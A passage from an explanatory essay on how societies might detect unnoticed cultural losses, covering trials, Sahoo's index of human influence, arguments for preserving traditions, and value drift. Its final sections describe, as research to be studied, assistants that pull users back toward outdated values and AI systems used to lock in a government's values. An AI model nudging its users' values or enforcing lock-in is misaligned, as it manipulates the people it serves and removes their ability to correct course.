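Watching videos gives her a steady enjoyment score of 1. In a one-month trial, videos would score three points higher than navigation. She would start to enjoy navigation more than videos after six years, but her total enjoyment from navigation would take twelve years to match what videos would have given her.

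But a twelve-year trial would have its own problems. People who hated navigation would have left by then, so the ratings of those who remained would make it look better than it was. Those who stayed might also have come to like whatever they had spent so long on, just as the grandchildren came to like open doors. It may be more useful to measure whether learners' enjoyment is rising than how high it is. After two years, the woman above would still give navigation a negative rating, but it would have risen from −2 to −1, while her rating of a worthless pastime might have stayed at −2.

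Trials also mislead when a good depends on other people. A woman who tries Wôpanâak by herself for a month will mostly find out whether she likes studying vocabulary. To learn what living in the language is like, she would need neighbours who spoke it.

Whoever runs the trial can decide the result in advance. A government that wanted to show that nobody missed the choir could lift the ban for four weeks, appoint an incompetent conductor, and publish the attendance figures. It would have offered people the choir again, but it would also have controlled how good the choir was.

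### What a measurement leaves open

Outsiders can also take measurements that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as blood tests, hours spent with friends, or the number of languages people speak. These can detect a change that nobody remembers or minds, but only if someone took comparable measurements before it happened.

Showing that something changed does not settle whether the change was bad. Nearly everyone would call a fall in life expectancy a loss, but changes in how people spend their time are harder to judge. If people spend half an hour a day less with friends than their parents did, they may be lonelier, or they may be spending that half hour with their children.

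Richards (2022) told MIT students in a lecture that the world has 6,000 to 7,000 languages and will probably lose at least half of them this century. He then asked whether this was good or bad, and heard arguments both ways. One loss he mentioned is that some things don't survive translation. At the end of the film *Sleepless in Seattle*, a man says that "we" had better go, and a woman thinks he means only himself and his son, until he holds out his hand to her. In Lardil, an Australian language with eight words for "we", she could not have misunderstood him.

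But people often give up a language because another one offers better work. Richards recalled a speech by Wayne Newell, who spent his life defending the Passamaquoddy language in Maine. When Newell was a child, racism was so severe that no Passamaquoddy person could hope for an office job, so nobody had that reason to improve their English. As the racism eased, people could become nurses and teachers, and the language came under more pressure. Counting speakers would show the decline but not that one of its causes was people becoming freer.

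Counts of speakers can be too high or too low. Some people claim out of pride to speak an ancestral language when they can't, and others deny speaking it because schools once punished them for it. A total also doesn't show whether children are learning the language. Navajo has around 120,000 speakers, by far the most of any Indigenous language in the United States, but fewer than half of Navajo children on the reservation now start kindergarten able to speak it.

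A controlling system can control what a measurement shows by choosing its categories. A platform that holds the only detailed records of how people spend their evenings could count an hour of scrolling through friends' photographs as time with friends. Its figures could be accurate to the minute and still not show that people had replaced seeing their friends with scrolling.

### An index of human influence

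Sahoo proposes an index meant to catch cultural change that people can't feel. It combines four scores, each running from 0 to 1:

- Production starts at 1 and falls as AI-made works take up more of the time people spend on culture, with fields such as music and news weighted by importance.
- Selection is the share of decisions about what to show people in which a human has real power to overrule the software. Channels that reach more people count for more.
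- Participation is the time people spend interacting with each other, divided by the time they spend interacting with people and AI together.
- Diversity is the variety of AI-made culture divided by the variety of human culture in the same place, with a maximum of 1.

If P, S, R and D are the four scores, in that order, and the weights w add up to 1, then

index = w₁P + w₂S + w₃R + w₄D

In an invented country, AI makes 40% of the music people listen to and 20% of the news they read. Music and news count equally, so production is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.70. A video platform reaches nine million people and lets humans overrule 10% of its choices. A broadcaster reaches three million, and humans are in charge of 90% of its choices. Selection is therefore (9 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.9) / 12, or 0.30. People spend 18 hours a week with each other and two with AI, so participation is 18/20, or 0.90.

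Sahoo measures diversity with Shannon entropy. When several options are equally common, the entropy is the number of times you double 1 to reach the number of options. If human culture is split evenly between four languages, its entropy is 2. If AI-made culture is split evenly between only two of them, its entropy is 1, and the diversity score is 1/2, or 0.50.

Five years later, the platform has hired editors and people talk to AI far more. The table shows the scores and the index calculated with three sets of weights. When one score has a weight of 70%, the other three have 10% each.

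| | Now | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Selection | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Participation | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Diversity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Index, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Index, 70% on participation | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Index, 70% on selection | 0.42 | 0.53 |

Whether the index shows that human influence has collapsed, slipped slightly or grown depends on its weights. Sahoo would have permanent citizens' assemblies set them, with members chosen by lot and places guaranteed for minority communities. This is fairer than leaving the weights to officials or companies. But the index exists because people may not notice that AI has changed what they value. If assembly members have come to prefer AI companions, they may sincerely decide that time with other people deserves little weight, and the index would then stop registering that change. Sahoo wants assemblies to meet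 before companies release a new kind of system, which would help with the first assembly, but the members of later ones would have grown up with the system.

Sahoo acknowledges that a community might knowingly choose more AI influence, and thinks the framework should respect that choice. It would be hard to tell such a community from one that AI had led to the same choice.

Other parts of the index have trouble with the independence condition too. Companies whose AI systems have a large audience would have to report those systems' contributions every quarter, so the companies with the most to hide would supply much of the data. The diversity score also has a shifting baseline, because it compares AI-made culture with whatever human culture exists at the time. If two of the country's four languages died out, human culture would be no more varied than the AI's, so the diversity score would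 rise from 0.50 to 1, and today's index, with equal weights, from 0.60 to 0.73. Sahoo notes that the minimum diversity requirement would need recalibrating if human culture shrank, but leaves this to the assemblies as well. Comparing every later year with a fixed early one would be safer.

A strength of this system is that a sudden fall in any one score would trigger an official review whatever the weights, though a slow fall might not. In the example, participation drops by 30 points over five years, or about six a year. If the assembly had set the trigger at ten points in twelve months, this drop would not require a review. Sahoo argues that cultural harm could not spread undetected for longer than the review period, but this holds only if the harm lowers a score fast enough to trigger a review.

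Even a perfectly measured index would show only who makes, chooses and shares culture. In Huxley's *Brave New World*, people write the slogans, other people decide what the public may see, and nobody talks to a machine for company, so production, selection and participation would all score close to 1. A high score is therefore no evidence that a culture is good. Sahoo designed the index to detect the influence of AI, not of human rulers, so this limit isn't a flaw in the design.

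### Comparing the checks

The four checks fail in different ways, so one can often supply what another lacks.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | How a system could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | That something existed, and often how it worked | What nobody wrote down, and how it felt to live with | Destroy or forge them, or start the series late |
| Other communities | That the thing is still possible, and what practising it involves | Differences between their version and the lost one | Cut off contact, or spread until no community is outside it |
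| Reopened options | Whether people want the thing once they can have it | Goods that take years or other people to enjoy | Control the length and quality of the trial |
| Outside measurements | Changes that nobody remembers or minds | Whether the change was bad | Choose the categories, weights or starting year, or supply the data |

Both revivals used more than one check. The Wampanoag documents left some sounds unclear, but speakers of related languages still used similar sounds. Mau could teach Thompson to read the swells, and Thompson learned much about the stars at the planetarium.

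Combining checks helps less when they share a source, as with the former workers who had all watched the same television series. A neighbouring village's account of the banned choir adds no evidence to a town history if the villagers learned about the choir from that history.

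## Is the risk of unnoticed loss a reason to preserve present ways of life?

The Wampanoag could revive their language because colonists and their own ancestors had left documents, and Hawaiians could learn traditional navigation because people on Satawal had never stopped practising it. Nobody had planned for either revival. People try to recover only what they know they have lost, so an unnoticed loss may be permanent. It therefore seems sensible for a society that expects such losses to protect practices, or at least the means of reviving them, while people still value them.

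This argument could support three aims. A town that fears for its choir could preserve the practice by paying people to sing. It could preserve the freedom to sing by keeping the hall open and preventing any ban on rehearsals, while accepting that the choir will close if no one turns up. Or it could preserve knowledge of choral music by storing scores and recordings and making sure somebody can still read the parts.

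A town can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. Compulsory choir practice would keep the choir going but take away people's freedom not to sing. The Wampanoag papers preserved a grammar for more than a century while nobody spoke the language. But the aims overlap when the knowledge is a skill, such as Mau Piailug's feel for the swells, because at least a few people have to keep practising to preserve it.

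### If nobody would notice a mistake

Suppose the town is thinking of replacing its choir with something new. In this invented example, the change is equally likely to make life better or worse by one point a year, and it will last fifty years unless someone reverses it. If people would notice a bad result and reverse it after five years, the expected gain is

0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 5 = 22.5 points

and the town should try it. If nobody would notice, a bad result would last the full fifty years, and the expected gain is

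0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 50 = 0

In the first case, the change is worth trying if it has more than about a 9% chance of turning out well. In the second, it needs more than a 50% chance.

The risk of unnoticed loss therefore removes a common reason for trying new things, which is that we can go back if they don't work. But it doesn't favour the choir over its replacement, because keeping the choir could also be an unnoticed mistake. The town should pay for the ability to notice a bad result and reverse it, which is worth up to 22.5 points here. A cupboard of scores, one trained conductor and a regular survey by outsiders would probably cost much less than that. To justify keeping the choir itself, we would need some reason to favour things that already exist.

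### Keeping something because it exists

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher on the left, thought we have reason to preserve present ways of life. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He thought we should value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not merely for the amount of value it has. He also thought that people can reasonably value something because of its relation to them, as a bride values her wedding dress. Finally, he thought we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

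Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the bias with Michelangelo's David. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed it and carved an even more beautiful Eve from the same rare material. On Cohen's view, he should not have done so unless Eve would have been a great deal better, and even then people should have regretted losing David.

We can put this as a rule. If the old thing has value x and the new one has value y, we should replace the old one only if

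y − x > b

where b is the extra weight we give the old thing because it exists. If the choir is worth 10 and b is 3, the town should turn down a replacement worth 12 and accept one worth 14. Cohen's bias therefore gives the choir an advantage that the risk of unnoticed loss did not.

But once the replacement exists, it would deserve the same extra weight, as Bader (2013) points out in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a collection of Cohen's essays. People who should regret the change beforehand might therefore have no reason to regret it afterwards. Suppose the town wrongly accepts the replacement worth 12 and later has the chance to move to the one worth 14. The gain would be only 2, less than the extra weight of 3, so the town should keep what it has. The same bias that would have favoured keeping the choir now favours keeping its mistaken replacement.

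Pugh and colleagues suggest that a thing's history matters more than its mere existence. If Michelangelo had finished Eve an hour ago and then thought of something better, the case for destroying Eve would be much stronger than the case for destroying David, which people have admired for centuries. On this view, a replacement would not gain the extra weight as soon as it exists, but it could gain it over time. After sixty years, the unlocked doors in the imagined platform's country would have a history of their own.

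*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) bases the reason to preserve things on people's attachments to them, which are painful to break. This explains why it would be cruel to close the choir while its members love it. It is less helpful against a controlling system that first weans people off singing, because there would then be no attachment to break. Cohen's first ground does not depend on attachment, so it would still apply, but only if the choir was valuable. Bader asks whether existing bad things should also get special treatment and, if so, what kind. Cohen's bias gives us no reason to preserve a bad custom, so we have to decide which customs are good before using it.

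### Heirs and custodians

In "The Normativity of Tradition", excerpted at length in God and the Good Life's *Scheffler*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how the fact that something is traditional could be a reason to do it. The mere fact that people did something in the past is no reason to repeat it, or we would have reason to repeat everything anyone has ever done. If we follow a tradition because it expresses good values, it seems we could act on those values without the tradition.

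Scheffler thinks this leaves out most of what a tradition gives people. He lists twelve reasons to follow one. For example, a tradition may contain experience that nobody could gather in a single lifetime, and people may follow it out of loyalty to parents who cared about it. Some of the other reasons concern time, since we can't return to a year we liked the way we can return to a home. A woman who sings the same carols every December does something her great-grandmother did and her great-grandchildren may do. She becomes an heir and a custodian, which can make her life seem more significant and lessen the significance of her death.

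Many of these reasons exist only while the tradition does, and Scheffler accepts that outsiders may not share them. They give the present singers a reason to teach their children, which is some support for acting before a loss, but much less of a reason to a grandchild who has never sung and feels no loyalty to anyone who did. So if the singers fail to pass the tradition on, much of the reason to revive it may disappear too.

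In *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, Kumar (2018) accepts that these considerations move people but doubts that they show it is rational to value a tradition for its own sake. If the carols matter because they save us from planning Christmas, or because they make us feel at home, something else might do this just as well. Scheffler did not claim to show that traditional reasons are ever binding. His account gives singers a good answer to anyone who calls their loyalty irrational, but it doesn't show that the town must pay for the choir.

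### Cultures kept going artificially

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to such payments on a larger scale in "Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative" (1992). Cultures grow, mix with their neighbours and sometimes die out. According to Waldron, people who try to preserve a culture usually pick a favourite version of it and insist that it stay the same whatever happens around it. This may damage the culture's ability to adapt, which kept it alive. He also denied that people need to belong to a single traditional culture. A man can live well in San Francisco on Chinese food, Italian opera and Jewish stories without belonging fully to the communities they came from.

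Kumar reports two replies by Scheffler to cosmopolitans who say this. The first is that someone who samples many traditions may miss the support that one of them would give a full member. The second is that cosmopolitans pay attention to how new ways of living arise but tend to overlook what is lost when an old one ends. The second point matters to the man in San Francisco more than he may realise, because he can enjoy Italian opera only if some people care enough to spend years training to sing it.

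Waldron's objection is strongest when people leave a practice freely. If a choir's members know what it offers, have other things to do on Thursdays and gradually leave, the decline in membership is some evidence of what the choir is worth to them, and a subsidy would hide it. The decline is much weaker evidence if the choir shrank because a platform stopped showing anyone its notices. Paying for new notices would then make people freer to choose, without dictating what they sing.

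People can also preserve a practice while changing it. The Wampanoag and the Hawaiians both added things of their own when they revived what they had lost. The problem of fixing a practice at one point in time is worse when a government pays only for authentic performances, because an official then has to decide which version is authentic. In Scotland, well-meaning officials might have paid for the clan tartans of 1822, many of which were recent inventions.

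### Would more of it be better?

People may also want to preserve things simply because they are used to them. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) cite a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. The researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price, and designated each group's own service as the status quo. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred what they had, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. About 58% of the other group also preferred what they had, and fewer than 6% chose the more reliable service.

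Bostrom and Ord define *status quo bias* as wrongly judging an option better because it is what we already have. They were writing about proposals to make people more intelligent, which many critics expected to have bad results overall. To check for the bias, they suggest asking about the opposite change. If we think both increasing and reducing something would be bad, we should be able to explain why the present amount is about right. If we can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

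Suppose a town's schools give every child two hours of singing a week and the council wants to cut this to one. The parents say that children would lose something valuable. Asked whether three hours would be better, they say no. They now have to explain what is special about two. Adapting Bostrom and Ord's possible replies, they might say:

- The schools have tried other amounts, and two hours worked best. This is a good answer if the trials were fair and the children's circumstances haven't changed since.
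- Any change would upset the timetable. This cost is real, but the schools would pay it once, whereas a better timetable could last for decades.
- A cut is riskier than an increase. The singing teachers might leave town, and the children might never learn what they had missed, but the council could easily drop a third hour next year.
- The change would not benefit the children now at school. This may be true of the oldest ones, but it hardly applies to a seven-year-old.

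The reply about risk is the argument from unnoticed loss. It meets the challenge because it gives the parents a reason to oppose the cut without claiming that two hours is ideal. Parents who give this reason should also be willing to try three hours for a year. If they refuse, the risk of losing the teachers probably isn't their real reason.

Bostrom and Ord also offer a stricter version, the double reversal test. Suppose a new exam takes one of the two hours, and the town opens an after-school singing club to replace it. Ten years later the government abolishes the exam and the schools get their hour back. If the parents don't want the town to close the club to keep the children at two hours, they apparently think three hours is better than two, in which case the town should have opened the club even without the exam.

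In Bostrom and Ord's example, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everybody's brain, and a permanent treatment makes up for it. When the poison disappears, it would be absurd to add more just to keep people's intelligence where it was. They accept that people might have got used to the treatment, but doubt that this could matter enough to justify opposing it. Being used to something matters more when the question is what people have come to want. The parents may like the club because it is good for their children or because it has been there for ten years. If the town had opened a betting shop instead, they might not want to close that either.

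The test is also less useful for deciding whether to let something disappear altogether. It relies on the fact that when we can have more or less of something, only a few amounts can be better than the amounts just above and below them. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large. Going from two hours of singing to one is a small change in that sense, but letting the last speaker of a language die without recording her is not. People can object to that without having a view about whether the world has the right number of languages.

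### Wrongs that nobody sees

Some of what we might preserve is probably morally wrong. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) gives two arguments that our society is committing serious, large-scale wrongs without knowing it. The first is that most other societies have done so. Williams mentions the Romans, who thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. That was progress, but they still crucified people and owned slaves, and had no idea how much more they needed to change.

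His second argument is that there are many ways to be badly wrong, so even if each is unlikely, it may be likely that at least one is real. If fifteen of our practices each have a 5% chance of being a terrible wrong, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them is a terrible wrong is

1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

The chances may not be independent. If one underlying question determines whether all fifteen practices are acceptable or none are, the chance that at least one is unacceptable is still only 5%. But it seems unlikely that our treatment of animals, prisoners and people not yet born depends on a single question.

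If Williams is right, a policy of preserving present ways of life would also preserve some wrongs. These wrongs are hard to notice for some of the same reasons that losses are. A Roman who grew up with slaves had no experience of a society without them, and the people who suffered most had the least chance to complain. So the fact that we would miss a practice is weak evidence that we should keep it.

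But the argument doesn't favour future ways of life over present ones. If nearly every society makes grave mistakes, our grandchildren's society will too, and one of its mistakes may be to give up something we were right to value. Williams concludes that a society should work to discover its mistakes and be ready to change quickly when it finds them. Some of the same preparations, such as keeping archives open and leaving people free to live differently, could help us discover a wrong we are committing now and help our grandchildren discover something they have lost.

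### The Amish and the telephone

Some communities already review changes before accepting them. The sociologist Donald Kraybill describes in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989) how the Old Order Amish, a Christian group living mostly in the United States, dealt with the telephone in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. Some families had installed one by the early 1900s. Church leaders banned telephones in the home in about 1910 because they thought these encouraged gossip and tied families to the outside world. Members could still use other people's telephones, and the church later allowed several families to share one in a small shed outdoors. A farmer could then walk to the shed to call the vet, but he would still visit his brother instead of ringing him.

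The church similarly bars members from owning cars but lets them pay for rides. Congregations are small enough for members to reach one another by buggy, and leaders feared that families with cars would scatter. The church can therefore explain why it stopped where it did, as Bostrom and Ord's test requires. It objected to what the telephone and the car would do to relations between neighbours, not to the devices themselves.

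The Amish also meet several of the requirements for noticing a loss. They have a stated standard, and each congregation reviews its rules twice a year before communion, when members say whether they are at peace with the rules. They live next door to people who accepted the telephone, so they can see how it changed their neighbors' visits. The shared sheds also let them relax the rule without giving it up.

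But an Amish community is also a controlling system, because it shapes what its members want. Children usually leave school at about fourteen. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not force Amish parents to send their children to high school. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had considered the parents' beliefs but hardly the children's. Only one of the three children in the case, Frieda Yoder, had testified. Douglas thought that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that the decision could deny the child that chance.

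The Amish could reply that nobody is born into membership. They baptise people as young adults, usually after some years of greater freedom, and the great majority choose to join. That is some evidence in favour of Amish life, but it would be stronger if an eighteen-year-old could leave with more than eight years of schooling and without living apart from nearly everybody she knows. Leaving after baptism is harder still, because the church shuns members who break their vows. Those who stay and are content have also had little chance to find out what else they might have enjoyed.

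Members can therefore notice a loss during the review only if the community's standard counts it as one. If visits between neighbours became rarer, somebody would raise it before communion. If a girl who might have been a good physicist never learned any physics, members would probably miss it, because her congregation doesn't regard higher education as something she should have had. Outsiders who want to copy the Amish could borrow the twice-yearly review and the trial periods, but they would do better to let people leave freely and ask those who have left what the standard leaves out.

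### Drift and lock-in

If no one maintains a standard, it may change a little in each generation. Suppose, on an invented scale, that people approve of any society whose values are within ten points of their own, and that each generation's values move eight points from its parents'. Every generation then approves of its children. But if the moves are all in the same direction, the grandchildren end up 16 points from their grandparents, who would reject their values. If the moves are in random directions, the typical distance grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of generations, but it still reaches 8 × √25, or 40 points, after 25 generations.

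Some AI safety writers worry that this could happen much faster. They imagine very capable AI systems that faithfully give people what they want, and technologies that let people change what they want. Each change might seem reasonable to the people who choose it, and the AI would help because they asked. After enough changes, their descendants might care about nothing that we would recognise as worth having. No one would have overruled anybody, and people would not feel at any stage that they had lost something.

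Critics of this worry reply that such an AI would surely foresee the problem and, if it cared about people, would not simply follow their latest wishes. That may be true, but it would need to know whose wishes to follow instead. If it tries to work out what people would want after careful reflection, the answer may depend on which generation reflects.

Other critics distinguish between learning and a change in what people ultimately care about. A man who wants everyone to be happy, but thinks foreigners don't feel pain as he does, will treat them differently once he learns he is wrong, though his ultimate aim is the same. These critics think we should welcome changes that come from learning and prevent the others. One of them would freeze people's ultimate values as soon as an AI could do it. But the cavalry officer of 1800 may have valued honour for its own sake. If someone had frozen his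 ultimate values then, duelling might have lasted as long as those values did.

This is the danger of *lock-in*, a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. Past rulers tried to fix their subjects' values in place, but the rulers died, their successors had other ideas and their officials disobeyed. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022) that advanced AI could remove these obstacles. A government could store a detailed description of its values in many digital copies, correct any errors in them, and have AI systems enforce the values. They thought such an arrangement might last for millions of years or more if no rival could overthrow it. They argued that this might become technically possible, but did not predict that anyone would do it.

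Lock-in need not involve a tyrant. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model in which everybody has a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and updates it by the rule

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × user's present values

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly it learns. Suppose a user's values move from 0 to 1 and stay there. If λ is 0.1, the estimate will reach about 0.65 after ten updates. If λ is 0.01, it will reach only about 0.10. In the model, the assistant also pulls its user towards the estimate, so a slow and influential assistant drags her back to what she used to want. Tomašev and colleagues found that this could trap individuals and whole groups in outdated values, and that assistants which adapted faster reduced the risk.

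The model also allows for what the researchers call a trust trap. People use their assistant more when it seems to share their values, and they may go on trusting it without complaint while both they and the assistant fall behind a changing world.

This simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, not how real assistants behave. An especially important assumption here is that some set of values best fits a society's present circumstances, and the model counts people as better off the closer their values are to it. Its creators say they are not making an ethical claim. In the platform's country, the best-fitting values might be those of someone who never minds being read. A fast-learning assistant would then lead its user away from her old love of privacy, and the model would score this as a gain.

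The philosopher William MacAskill wants to avoid both dangers. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that no society is yet wise enough to fix its values for good, and that we should keep many options open while people go on learning. He admits this is paradoxical, because a free and varied society might have to lock in a few institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything else. These might include free speech and the right to leave a community.

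Even these few rules would impose some of our values on people who had no say, though the burden differs a good deal between the three aims. If we required every future town to keep a choir, people would have to spend time on something they might dislike. If we guaranteed their freedom to sing, they would only have to put up with neighbours who sang. If we left them the scores and a way to read them, they could ignore the scores for two hundred years. But they would have to maintain the building that held them, and someone would occasionally have to learn to read music without yet knowing why it was worth the effort.
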